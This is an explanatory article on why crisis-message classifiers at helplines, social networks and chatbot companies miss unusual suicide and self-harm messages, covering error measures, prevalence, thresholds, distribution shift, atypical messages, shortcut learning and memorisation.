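# Why classifiers miss unusual crisis messages: distribution shift and out-of-distribution detection

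## How crisis-message classifiers work and how their errors are counted

A crisis-message classifier is a program that sorts messages by whether the writer appears to be at risk of suicide, self-harm or similar serious harm. Text-based helplines, social networks and chatbot companies use these classifiers because they receive more messages than their staff could read in time. Classifiers learn from examples, and in most examples of crisis messages, people say outright that they want to die or use phrases common among people in the same state. Other people in danger hint, write in metaphor or code, or mention the danger in passing, and a classifier can score their messages as harmless. Distribution shift is a difference between the training examples and the messages a classifier receives in use. Out-of-distribution detection is a family of methods for detecting inputs unlike the training data,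 so that a system can pass them to a person instead of relying on its own score.

### From labelled messages to an action

*Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes each part of a typical crisis-detection system, which the American telehealth company Cerebral ran in 2022. Cerebral's patients write to their care teams about appointments and prescriptions, and occasionally in a crisis. Before the system existed, a response took over nine hours on average.

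To build the classifier, people first read old messages and marked each one as a possible crisis or not. Suicidal or homicidal thoughts, domestic violence and self-injury all counted, and so did ambiguous messages, such as a plea for help with no details. Crises were so rare that random sampling found few of them. The team kept only messages that contained at least one of 275 crisis-related words or phrases, labelled 596 of these at random, and found 17 crises. It then used a log of crises that staff had already handled, labelled the messages those patients had written in the preceding week, and found 365 more. Nearly all the crisis messages in the finished set of 1,202 therefore came from patients whose crisis was already on record.

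Training turns the labels into a way of scoring new messages. Cerebral's program cuts each message into phrases of one to five words and weights the phrases according to how well they separate the two groups. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, adds up the weights and converts the sum into an estimated probability between 0 and 1. Facebook's *Under the hood suicide prevention tools powered by AI* (2018) describes much the same procedure. A phrase much more common in posts expressing suicidal thoughts gets a positive weight, and one much more common in other posts gets a negative weight. Facebook later added neural networks, which also produce a score but can treat different words with similar meanings alike.

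Before a classifier's scores can be used, somebody has to choose a threshold and decide what happens to messages that score above it. Every ten minutes, Cerebral's program posted those messages to a staff channel, where a crisis specialist read each one and marked whether the flag was correct. The median time from a patient's message to a specialist's decision fell to between 8 and 13 minutes.

The harmless examples in the training data matter as much as the genuine ones. Facebook's first model sent reviewers too many harmless posts because people often exaggerate about death, for instance when they complain about homework. According to *How Facebook AI Helps Suicide Prevention* (Card, 2018), the team made progress when it stopped drawing its harmless examples from all ordinary posts and instead used posts that worried users had reported but trained reviewers had judged not to show a risk.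 The classifier learned finer distinctions from these hard cases.

### Where services use them

Crisis Text Line, an American charity whose volunteers counsel people by text message, uses a classifier to order its queue. It began in 2013 with a list of 50 words. The list wrongly flagged people who wrote that they were not suicidal, and it missed people who described an attempt under way without using a listed word. According to Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives*, the learned model that replaced the list cut false alarms by 52% and the miss rate by 13%. The charity's *Detecting Crisis* describes a later model that identified 86% of texters at severe imminent risk from their first conversations. The other 14% still reached a counsellor, but without the priority a flag would have given them.

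No counsellor reads every post on a social network, so an unflagged post may never reach a reviewer. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses AI to find worrying posts and to decide which reported posts, videos and livestreams its staff see first, according to its *Suicide prevention* page. Staff then judge whether to offer support or contact the emergency services. Meta made over 19,000 referrals to the emergency services in 2025, according to its *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026).

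Chatbot companies run classifiers alongside their chatbots. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, describes its classifier as a small AI model that scans active conversations. When it detects possible suicidal thoughts, or fiction centred on suicide or self-harm, a banner points the user to helplines and trained professionals. Since July 2026, Meta has also used a dedicated system to look for signs of risk in teenagers' conversations with its chatbot. An employee reviews each flagged chat before Meta alerts a supervising parent.

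### Recognising a message and predicting an outcome

All these systems are meant to recognise when a message expresses a crisis. A careful reader can, at least in principle, judge this from the message and its context. People often confuse this task with predicting whether the writer will later attempt suicide or come to other harm. Those outcomes are known only later, and nobody predicts them well.

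*Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of patients leaving psychiatric wards. Clinicians had judged 70% of those who later harmed themselves to be not at risk, and about 80% of the patients they had rated as high-risk did not go on to harm themselves. Machine learning has not solved the problem. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies and found that between 6% and 17% of the people whom the algorithms marked as high-risk went on to have the predicted outcome. Prediction is difficult partly because suicidal states change fast. In research cited by Teismann and colleagues, between 11% and 17% of respondents reported neither suicidal thoughts nor a plan before their attempt, so their earlier messages could hardly have expressed any.

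None of this counts against recognising crisis messages, because a flag on a genuine crisis message is correct even if the writer is safe a week later, as most will be. Teismann and colleagues also discuss assessments in which the clinician describes the suicidal thoughts and behaviour already present without making a forecast, which is much closer to what a message classifier is for.

The labels used to train a crisis classifier can depend on information that is missing from the messages it reads. Crisis Text Line trained its first learned model on texters' opening messages, but the labels came from a survey that counsellors filled in after the whole conversation. *Text Psychometrics*, which also drew on the service's data, defined the highest-risk group as the cases in which staff had called the emergency services. A counsellor who has asked about plans and timing knows things that the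 opening messages may not contain. Some of the messages counted as misses for a classifier trained this way are therefore ones in which no reader could have seen the danger.

### Four measures of error

Once people have agreed on the labels, every message falls into one of four groups: crisis messages the classifier flags, crisis messages it misses, other messages it flags (false alarms), and other messages it does not flag. The usual measures are ratios of these counts.

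Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of genuine crisis messages that the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of other messages that it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value, also called precision, is the share of flagged messages that are genuine. Accuracy, the share of all messages sorted correctly, is nearly useless when crises are rare. If 0.15% of messages are crises, a program that never flags anything is 99.85% accurate.

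Unlike these measures, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen crisis message scores above a randomly chosen other message, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. It can also be used to assess people's predictions. *Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score* cites a study in which clinicians' predictions had an AUROC of 0.73 for later suicide attempts and 0.55 for deaths by suicide.

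Each measure also depends on which messages the testers chose. Cerebral's classifier had an AUROC of 0.82 on the first test set and 0.975 on a month of live messages. Swaminathan and colleagues think this is probably because many of the harmless messages in the first set came from patients in the days before a crisis and were hard to tell from crisis messages, whereas live traffic includes many thank-you notes and scheduling messages. Specificity rose from 0.12 to 0.970 with the threshold unchanged. The 0.970 covers only live messages that contained a crisis-related term. Across all live messages, daily specificity was between 0.994 and 0.999.

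Sensitivity is the hardest of the four to measure in live use. Cerebral's specialists read every flagged message, so they saw every false alarm. But they learned of a miss only if another employee came across the message and passed it on, and the researchers presumed that all other unflagged messages were harmless. Company policy required staff to pass on all crisis messages, so the count may be nearly complete. Still, if a message was unusual enough that both the program and a busy employee missed it, the researchers would have counted it as a correct decision by the program. Any such misses would make the true live sensitivity lower than the reported 0.975.

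### What rarity does to a good classifier

*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) reports a sensitivity of 0.990 and a specificity of 0.992 for one filter on simulated messages. If a classifier with those rates screened a million messages, 2% of which were crisis messages, it would flag 19,800 of the 20,000 crisis messages and miss 200. It would also flag 0.8% of the 980,000 other messages, or 7,840 false alarms. About 72% of the messages it flagged would be crisis messages.

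Now let the share of crisis messages, or prevalence, fall to 0.15%. The classifier is exactly as good as before, but it has only 1,500 crisis messages to find, while the false alarms barely change. About 16% of its flags are right. In general,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)).

| Share of crisis messages | Rightly flagged, per million messages | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
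|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 495,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 99% |
| 2% | 19,800 | 200 | 7,840 | 72% |
| 0.15% | 1,485 | 15 | 7,988 | 16% |
| 0.05% | 495 | 5 | 7,996 | 6% |

The top row represents a test set in which half the messages are crisis messages, which is why results on such sets look much better than results in real use.

The two lowest rates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Because this is a share of users rather than messages, it illustrates only how rare such events are. OpenAI separately estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts. It cautioned that both numbers are hard to measure and may change.

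Filtering messages by keyword before classifying them can reduce this effect. At Cerebral, 0.55% of all live messages were crises, compared with 5.4% of those containing a term from the filter's list. Because the classifier scored only messages with a listed term, 66% of its flags were right. Without the filter, the same sensitivity and specificity would have made about 15% right. But the filter also discards some crisis messages. Four of the 17 misses that the team reviewed contained no listed term. The list did not include "tired of being alive", for example.

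### Choosing the threshold

The other remedy for false alarms is a higher threshold. For 72% of flags to be correct again at 0.15% prevalence, a designer would have to cut false alarms from 7,988 to about 590 per million messages, which means a specificity of 0.9994. Raising the threshold that far will normally lower sensitivity too, because some genuine messages score no higher than the harmless ones the designer wants to exclude. Designers still have a practical reason to raise it, because a reviewer with thousands of harmless posts to read reaches the genuine ones late. Facebook, for example, wanted few false reports so that its reviewers could get to people in danger quickly.

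The best threshold for flagging a message depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Let *p* be the probability that a message is a crisis message. The expected harm is *p* times the harm of a miss if the message is left unflagged, and (1 − *p*) times the harm of a false alarm if it is flagged. If a miss is *R* times as harmful as a false alarm, flagging does less expected harm whenever *p* is above 1/(1 + *R*).

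At Cerebral, Swaminathan and colleagues asked six clinicians, managers and data scientists how many false alarms they would read to avoid one miss. After discussion, the group settled on 20. If the scores are calibrated, so that about 5% of messages scored at 0.05 are crises, this ratio implies a threshold of 1/21, or 0.048. The threshold in use was lower, at 0.01.

A threshold of 0.048 is lenient where crises are common, but it is harder to reach where they are rare. With *R* at 20 and a prevalence of 2%, a message reaches the threshold only if a person in crisis is at least about 2.5 times as likely as anyone else to use its wording. At a prevalence of 0.15%, they have to be about 33 times as likely. An explicit statement of intent may well meet that requirement, but a hint that people in no danger also use may not, even if the designers weigh misses heavily and the calculation is flawless.

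The ratio depends on the action taken. A needless helpline banner distracts the user only briefly, so a chatbot company can tolerate many of them. A needless police visit is much more serious, and alerts to parents fall somewhere in between. In *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026), which covers repeated searches on Instagram rather than messages, Meta warned that too many alerts would make them less useful, but it still chose a threshold that errs on the side of caution. It applied the same approach to chatbot conversations, alerting the parent if a teenager's intent is ambiguous. That rule can help only with conversations the classifier has already flagged, because the reviewers never see the rest.

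## What makes a message out of distribution

Cerebral's classifier performed much better on live messages than on its first test set, and only the messages were different. A classifier's error rate depends on where the messages come from, so it matters how two sources can differ.

### Ways a source of messages can change

Let *x* be the text of a message and *y* its correct label, either "crisis" or "other". A data distribution, written *p*(*x*, *y*), gives the probability that a message drawn at random from some source has that text and that label. Nobody can write out the distribution for a real helpline. Developers treat their labelled messages as a sample from it, and their test results carry over to live use only if the live messages come from much the same distribution. Probability theory gives two ways to break it up:

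*p*(*x*, *y*) = *p*(*x*) *p*(*y* | *x*) = *p*(*y*) *p*(*x* | *y*).

*p*(*x*) is how often each text turns up, and *p*(*y* | *x*) is how likely a message with that text is to be a crisis message. *p*(*y*) is the share of messages with each label, and *p*(*x* | *y*) describes how people in each group write. The chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in the textbook Dive into Deep Learning defines the three standard kinds of shift by which of these terms changes.

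In covariate shift, *p*(*x*) changes but *p*(*y* | *x*) does not. If a helpline for adults opens to schoolchildren, messages about exams and parents become more common, but a given message may be as likely as before to come from someone in danger.

In label shift, the label distribution *p*(*y*) changes, but *p*(*x* | *y*), the distribution of messages given the label, does not. For example, the share of crisis messages might double over a holiday while people in crisis and everyone else write the same way as before. The textbook recommends assuming label shift when the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms. Being in crisis causes what people write in much the same way.

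In concept shift, *p*(*y* | *x*) changes because a label or a word has come to mean something else. A helpline causes an immediate concept shift when it starts to count self-injury without suicidal intent as a crisis. Changes in language cause slower shifts. Harrigian and Dredze (2022), in *The Problem of Semantic Shift in Longitudinal Monitoring of Social Media*, give the example of "lonely", which is a weaker sign of depression around Valentine's Day. They also traced a jump in the use of "suicide" in August 2019 to news of Jeffrey Epstein's death. Meaning can also differ between communities. Iacob and Uban (2026) compared psychology abstracts with Reddit comments and found that the two groups use many psychological terms differently.

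These categories overlap. A phrase might be 2.5 times as common in crisis messages as in others. If 2% of all messages are crisis messages, about 5% of the messages with that phrase are. If the prevalence falls to 0.15%, only 0.4% are. This is label shift, because people in each group still write the same way, but *p*(*y* | *x*) has changed too. Papers also use these names inconsistently. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a large review, uses "label shift" for a change in *p*(*y* | *x*), so it is safer to go by the formula.

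Cerebral's case is closest to a fourth kind of shift, which *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls sub-population shift. The data come from a mixture of groups, and only the proportions of those groups change. At Cerebral, harmless messages that were hard to tell from crisis messages probably made up a larger share of the first test set than of the live traffic.

The kind of shift determines what developers can do about it. Under covariate shift, they can weight each training example by how much more common its text is in the new source, so that five examples of a dialect can count as fifty. Weighting cannot help with a phrase that had no chance of appearing in the training data, because the required weight would be infinite. Under label shift, they can estimate the new prevalence without labelling anything. If a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.990 and a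 specificity of 0.992 flags 1% of messages, the prevalence π must satisfy 0.990π + 0.008(1 − π) = 0.01, which makes it about 0.2%. Concept shift usually requires new labels. In the textbook's extreme case, people swap the words "cat" and "dog" while the pictures stay the same, and no method that examines only the pictures could detect the change.

### Semantic and background features

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, divide up the text itself. They assume that any numerical representation of a text, φ(*x*), consists of two separate parts. The semantic features, φₛ, carry information about the label, and the background features, φ_b, such as genre or style, carry none. In symbols:

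- φ(*x*) = [φₛ(*x*); φ_b(*x*)]
- *p*(*x*) = *p*(φₛ(*x*)) *p*(φ_b(*x*))
- *p*(φ_b(*x*) | *y*) = *p*(φ_b(*x*))
- *p*(φₛ(*x*) | *y*) ≠ *p*(φₛ(*x*))

The second line means that background and semantic features are independent, so the style of a text can't be used to predict its semantic features. The third line means that background features are equally common in every category, and the fourth means that semantic features are more common in some categories than in others.

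Moving from film reviews to book reviews is a background shift, because "book" replaces "movie" but "best" and "beautifully" still indicate praise. A flight-booking system that receives a request for meal vouchers faces a semantic shift, because the request belongs to a category it was never trained on. Arora and colleagues accept that both shifts often happen together, and they classify each case by the dominant one. They found that the better detection method depends on which shift dominates.

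Some changes at a crisis line fit this scheme easily. For example, a helpline that adds web chat to its text service may see a background shift, in which messages get longer and better punctuated but people describe their danger in the same words.

Suppose someone writes "I think I'm ready for the credits to roll", meaning that they want to die, and no training message used that image. Unlike in the meal vouchers example, the training data already included this category of message. But the difference is more than a change of style, because the film image is the only part of the message that conveys the danger.

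Researchers would classify this message differently depending on how they define "semantic shift". Arora and colleagues formally define it as a change in the distribution of semantic features, which has happened here. They also count some cases without a new category, such as film reviews that people had minimally edited to reverse the verdict. But *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for unseen categories and calls changes that preserve the label covariate shifts. By that definition the metaphor is a covariate shift, like a cartoon version of a photograph. *DEEPLENS* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2023) equates semantic shift in text with concept drift, which doesn't fit the metaphor either because no existing text has changed its label. A detector's good score on "semantic shift" is therefore weak evidence that it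 would catch new metaphors, unless its test set contained old categories expressed in new ways.

The metaphor also fits poorly with the assumptions behind the split, because the same word can be background in one message and semantic in another, depending on the words around it. In a chat about films, "credits" is part of the topic and doesn't indicate danger, but in a late-night message to a helpline, the label may depend entirely on that word.

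Arora and colleagues derive that *p*(*y* | *x*) is proportional to *p*(φₛ(*x*) | *y*) *p*(*y*). The background does not appear in this expression, so an ideal classifier could ignore it. But the derivation needs the two parts to be independent within each category, and the four assumptions guarantee only that they are independent overall. Crisis messages can easily violate independence within a category, because the setting changes what the words mean. *SuiChat-CN* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study of Chinese group chats, describes a person who wrote explicitly about suicide after losing a game. Psychologists rated the risk as low because a friend's reply made clear that this was passing frustration. They rated another person's risk as high, although that person's words looked harmless, because the surrounding messages expressed a lasting sense that life was meaningless.

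Arora and colleagues say they adopted the clean split for simplicity. It is still useful for asking which part of a message conveys the danger and whether the training data contained anything like that part.

### The atypical message and what people confuse it with

An atypical message is a genuine member of a category that resembles few or none of the training examples of that category. The idea comes from psychology, where a penguin is a standard example of an atypical bird. Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, turn it into a score for any input:

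*a*(*x*) = −max over *y* of log *p*(*x* | *y*).

An input gets a high score only if it is improbable in every category, so the score misses unusual crisis messages that look like ordinary harmless ones. Suppose a note about house keys has a probability of one in a million among harmless messages and one in a billion among crisis messages. The formula uses the larger probability and gives 13.8, whereas the crisis category alone would give 20.7. If the writer is in danger, the note is a very unusual crisis message, but it still gets the lower score.

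A message is atypical if the training set contains few similar examples of its category, and rare if its source seldom produces it. People often confuse the two. If a lighthouse keeper writes "I want to kill myself", the message is rare, but a classifier will have been trained on many examples of that statement. An atypical message may also be common in live use. Of the high-risk conversations that Wang and colleagues studied, 37.6% contained only indirect signals. Such messages were common in that sample but would be atypical for a classifier trained on explicit posts.

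Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, use "atypical" more narrowly, for examples that are rare but still have some probability under the training distribution. Out-of-distribution examples have none. Developers often cannot tell the two apart from a training set. Cerebral's had 382 crisis messages. If one crisis message in a thousand used a certain metaphor, a random sample of that size would contain no instance of it about 68% of the time, so the developers could not tell from its absence whether it was rare in their source or never occurred there. The difference matters because collecting more messages from the same source would eventually supply a rare expression, but not one that never occurs there. Seedat and colleagues suggest that practitioners consider filtering out-of-distribution examples from a dataset as likely errors. With crisis messages,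 that could remove messages from people whom the classifier already misses.

An ambiguous message may be entirely typical, but a careful reader cannot classify it from the available information. Yuksekgonul and colleagues distinguish ambiguity from atypicality by plotting a model's confidence against atypicality. A picture that could be either a hog or a comic book is typical but justifiably gets low confidence, while a toy hog unlike anything in the training data may get unwarranted high confidence. More training examples can help with an atypical message, whereas an ambiguous one calls for more context or a question to the writer. Test sets often leave out ambiguous cases. Wang and colleagues discarded samples on which their annotators reached no consensus, so their benchmark does not measure performance on those samples.

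A message written to deceive a filter differs from an atypical one in purpose. Its writer knows or suspects that a program is checking the text and alters it to get past the program. Spammers do this and adapt when the filter improves. People in crisis sometimes do it too, for example because they fear that a parent or the police will find out, so a message meant to deceive a filter can still be genuine. The purpose may not be clear from the text alone, since a person can pick up an altered spelling from friends without thinking about filters.

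Finally, a message may belong to a category that the labels don't cover. A classifier that sorts messages into suicidal thoughts, self-injury, domestic violence and routine business has no label for a report of a flood. If the labels are just "crisis" and "other", they cover every message, and an unknown category can only be a kind of "other" that the training set did not include.

### Six messages sorted

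The invented messages below all go to a classifier trained on texts that adults sent to an American helpline. Nearly all the texts are in English, a few come from bilingual people, and most of the crisis messages are explicit.

| Message | Best description | Why one might disagree |
|---|---|---|
| "lost again, someone just kill me lol" | Ambiguous: probably a joke, but the text does not prove it | With the preceding game chat visible, it is an ordinary harmless message |
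| "I cannae thole being here any mair" (Scots: I can't bear being here any more) | Atypical crisis message, out of distribution | "Here" may mean a job or a town, which would make it ambiguous |
| "Insurance papers and passwords are in the blue folder. Can you take the dog from Friday?" | Atypical crisis message, if the writer is putting their affairs in order before a suicide attempt | Someone going on holiday could send the same text, so a reader without context should call it ambiguous |
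| "No sé, I just don't want to seguir aquí" (I don't know, I just don't want to go on being here) | Rare but in-distribution crisis message | If the developers had removed texts containing Spanish, it would be out of distribution |
| "typing it like this so the app won't tell my mum, i dont want to be a l i v e" | Written to deceive a filter, and a genuine crisis message | Without the explanation, the spacing could be a habit or a joke |
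| "The river's in the downstairs flat and my neighbour can't get out" | Unknown category | With only two labels it counts as "other", unless the service also covers danger to third parties |

The Scots message and the note about the dog are both atypical crisis messages, but only the Scots message contains words that are rare or absent in every category of the training data. A program that looks for unfamiliar text could detect those words. The note resembles hundreds of harmless messages about paperwork and pets. It is a crisis message because of the writer's situation, which the text does not mention.

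Dialect also shows why it is risky to treat style as background. A Scottish spelling such as "cannae" for "can't" is not evidence of danger, but "thole" is, because the writer uses it to say they cannot bear things. Similarly, "no sé" could be dropped from the mixed-language message without loss, but "seguir aquí" is essential to its meaning.

### Out of distribution relative to what

Whether a message is out of distribution depends on the classifier's training set. The Scots message would be in-distribution, and perhaps quite typical, for a classifier trained on messages to a Glasgow helpline. Arora and colleagues relied on this in their experiments, using each of three collections of reviews as the training data in some tests and as the out-of-distribution data in others. If developers retrain a classifier with enough Scots messages, later ones will no longer be out of distribution.

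Even with a fixed training set, a single message is rarely enough to tell whether the distribution has shifted. The same text, "I want to die", may come from the original helpline or from a new platform where people write quite differently. Shift is a difference between two sources, and comparing many messages from each is the most reliable way to detect it. An unusual message may also be an outlier from the original source, without any shift, as Li and colleagues note.

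A claim that a classifier "works out of distribution" means little unless its makers name the training and test datasets and say how they differ. Farquhar and Gal warn in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not* that using the term loosely leads researchers to believe they have made general progress when their results hold only in limited cases.

Most modern text classifiers are trained on more than one dataset. In pretraining, a language model learns patterns from a huge body of unlabelled text. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of labelled messages. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* therefore distinguishes between the pretraining, fine-tuning and test distributions, and a shift can occur between any two of them.

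A message can be out of distribution for fine-tuning even if it is in distribution for pretraining. In *MentalBERT*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2021) continued pretraining two general language models on 13.7 million sentences from Reddit's mental-health forums, including r/SuicideWatch, then fine-tuned them on several labelled datasets. One of these datasets drew on users of r/SuicideWatch and had only 993 training examples. A metaphor in a new message could be missing from those examples but appear many times in the pretraining text. The model could have learned which words the metaphor usually appears with, but it would have had no example in which a person had labelled the metaphor as a sign of risk.

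This partial exposure helped little on that dataset. After the extra pretraining, one general model's F1, a score that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, rose from 58.0 to 58.3, while the other's fell from 60.3 to 58.6. With 490 test examples, differences this small may be due to chance. The extra pretraining improved results on most of the other datasets.

Outsiders often cannot check what text the largest models were pretrained on. Researchers therefore usually assume, without verifying it, that their test data differ from the training data, which the review calls "assumed shift". *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes an experiment that removed this uncertainty by controlling the training data. The researchers trained a small language model from scratch on computer-generated children's stories with no spelling mistakes, then added mistakes to create inputs that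 were definitely unfamiliar to it.

Pretraining reduces the number of messages that are unfamiliar to a classifier, because a broad body of text covers dialects, languages and metaphors that no helpline could collect. It can also make a classifier look more robust than it is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, points out that a model can do well on a benchmark because the benchmark resembles its pretraining data, and still fail when the goal or the form of interaction changes. A model pretrained on public forums may score well on forum posts for this reason. A helpline that adopts it will receive private messages, often without the history a forum thread provides, and will apply its own rules about what counts as a crisis. Only testing the model on labelled messages from the helpline can show how well it handles them.

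## Why training on typical examples leads to misses on unusual ones

Developers normally train a classifier to make as few errors as possible on their labelled messages. A classifier can do very well by that standard and still miss most unusual crisis messages. The argument runs as follows:

1. Training minimises the average error on a sample of labelled messages.
2. Unusual crisis messages are a small part of the sample, so errors on them hardly affect the average.
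3. The features that settle typical cases are absent from unusual ones.
4. A model can therefore score well by relying on those features and still miss the unusual messages.

This shows only that such misses can happen. How common they are depends on how well the premises describe real models, and some of them are open to serious objections.

The usual training method is called empirical risk minimisation. A loss function ℓ gives each prediction a penalty, which grows as the prediction gets further from the correct label. Training then searches for the model parameters θ with the lowest average penalty over the *n* labelled examples:

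(1/*n*) Σ ℓ(θ; *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ).

Training gives every example the same weight, so a group's influence depends on its size. If indirect crisis messages make up 2.5% of the sample, a model that gets all of them wrong can still be 97.5% accurate. Collecting more messages from the same source adds examples of each rare expression but doesn't change the group's share of the sample. *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) proves that the model with the lowest possible error on the distribution it was trained on can be nearly perfect there and still fail on another.

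### A toy case

Suppose the developers have 1,000 crisis messages and 1,000 non-crisis messages. Of the crisis messages, 950 contain an explicit phrase, and the other 50 contain only an indirect cue, such as asking someone to take the writer's dog. Of the non-crisis messages, 10 contain the phrase, perhaps in a joke, and 40 contain the cue.

| | Flag the phrase only | Flag the phrase or the cue |
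|---|---|---|
| Crisis messages flagged, of 1,000 | 950 | 1,000 |
| False alarms among 1,000 other messages | 10 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| False alarms among 100,000 other messages | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| Share of flags that are right | 49% | 17% |

On the balanced sample, adding the cue catches the remaining 50 crisis messages but creates 40 false alarms, so only 10 more of the 2,000 messages are classified correctly. That gain is so small that, by chance, the cue would not improve accuracy in about 15% of samples of this size.

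With 100,000 other messages, which is closer to real traffic, using the cue lowers accuracy. It still adds 50 correct flags, but it also adds 4,000 false ones, or 80 for each extra crisis message. The staff at Cerebral were willing to read 20 false flags per crisis message. Even by that standard, the developers should ignore the cue and accept missing all 50 indirect messages.

Now suppose that 40% of crisis messages in live use are indirect, close to the 37.6% of high-risk conversations in the Chinese group chats that Wang and colleagues studied. The phrase rule's sensitivity falls from 95% to 60%, but its accuracy on all 101,000 messages falls only from 99.0% to 98.6%, so a team that tracked accuracy would hardly notice. The cue would now be worth using, because it would find 400 more crisis messages, with 10 false alarms for each one. Because the developers trained on the wrong mix of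 messages, they chose the wrong rule and overestimated how well it would work.

### Shortcuts and partial rules

Neural networks often learn features that nobody intended. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data from the training distribution but fails on data from elsewhere. The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network sorted new pictures correctly as long as this pattern held, but its accuracy dropped to chance when the researchers moved the shapes. It had learned to sort by location instead of shape, and either rule fit the training pictures.

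This happens partly because the most common loss function encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. In the toy case, once a network has learned the explicit phrase, learning the cue lowers the loss only a little. Geirhos and colleagues add that larger datasets rarely remove shortcuts, because the additional data usually contains the same misleading patterns.

Mental-health data can contain shortcuts too. In *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026) trained models to detect depression from interview transcripts, giving some models only the participant's words and others only the interviewer's. On an Italian dataset, one type of model had an average F1 of 0.79 with the participants' words and 0.98 with the interviewers'. In two American datasets, the models relied heavily on a few questions, such as whether the person still went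 to therapy and whether it was useful. Interviewers ask the second question only after certain answers to the first, so a model can learn something about the participant from whether it was asked. But on the held-out test interviews of one American dataset, the same type of model did better with the participants' words, with an F1 of 0.68 against 0.53. A crisis classifier trained on whole helpline conversations could pick up a similar shortcut from the counsellors' replies, which would not help it classify a first message, because no counsellor has replied yet.

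An explicit statement of suicidal intent is real evidence of danger, so it is not a shortcut in this sense. Geirhos and colleagues describe a closer parallel in image classifiers that recognise animals mainly by texture. Fur is a real property of cats, but these classifiers label a cat shape with elephant skin as an elephant. A crisis classifier may similarly treat one real sign of danger as if it defined the whole category. Developers may find this harder to notice than a shortcut, because every feature the classifier uses looks sensible.

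A classifier can also learn the features of a particular forum instead of signs of danger. In *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification*, Boulila, Varone and colleagues (2026) trained models to sort Reddit posts into anxiety, depression, schizophrenia and suicidal ideation. The labels came from the forum where each post appeared, so a classifier could score well by recognising anything typical of that forum. Boulila and colleagues warn that a model trained on such labels may learn patterns specific to the dataset.

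### Why networks memorise rare examples

The toy rules ignore the unusual messages, but a large neural network can learn the common pattern and also fit every exception. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues demonstrated this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) with BERT, then a standard language model. They fine-tuned it to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. Training examples containing words such as "never" and "nobody" were usually labeled as contradictions, so they divided the examples into six groups, by label and by whether they contained such a word.

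BERT correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group. On new examples, it was right 82.5% of the time overall but only 65.7% of the time in its worst group. An image classifier for hair colour had a larger gap, with 94.8% accuracy overall and 41.1% in its worst group. The emphasis on average error can't be the whole explanation, because these networks had almost no training error in any group, yet what they learned about the unusual examples often did not carry over to new ones.

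Feldman (2019) explains in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* why fitting such exceptions is still worthwhile. In this theory, each category is a mixture of a few common subpopulations and a long tail of rare ones. Crisis messages might include a large subpopulation of plain statements and many small ones, each with its own metaphor or circumstances. A learning algorithm may be unable to classify members of a subpopulation correctly until it has trained on at least one of them.

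Suppose a training set of *n* messages contains exactly one with a certain metaphor. Learning its label is useful if the metaphor occurs in roughly one message in *n*, because more people will use it, but practically useless if it occurs in one in a billion. The algorithm cannot distinguish these cases from a single example, so to learn the useful labels it has to memorise the useless ones too, along with some that are wrong.

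Feldman measures the memorisation of an example as the probability that the model classifies it correctly after training on the full dataset, minus the same probability after training without that example. A value near 1 means that the rest of the data would not have led the model to the right answer.

Fitting rare examples can greatly reduce error. In one calculation, Feldman assumes 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations, with the frequency of the *i*-th most common subpopulation proportional to 1/*i*. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones from their subpopulation, and an algorithm that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable.

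Helplines have good reason to prevent memorisation, because crisis messages are extremely private and a model that memorises them may leak them. Differential privacy, a training method that strictly limits the influence of any single example, prevents a model from memorising individual labels. In an experiment that Feldman cites, it lowered accuracy on photographs of house numbers from 92.8% to 82.7%. The theory predicts that most of the lost accuracy is on rare subpopulations. Compressing a model to make it cheaper to run can have a similar effect.

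Later work supports the theory, but it is unclear how widely it applies. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, describes another proof that accurate learning from long-tailed data requires memorising one-off examples, but cautions that the settings in such proofs may not resemble typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised examples can help with new combinations of rare features. A classifier that had learned a Scots word from one message and a metaphor from another might then recognise a message containing both. Neither theory gives much reason to expect a classifier to recognise an expression that resembles nothing in its training data.

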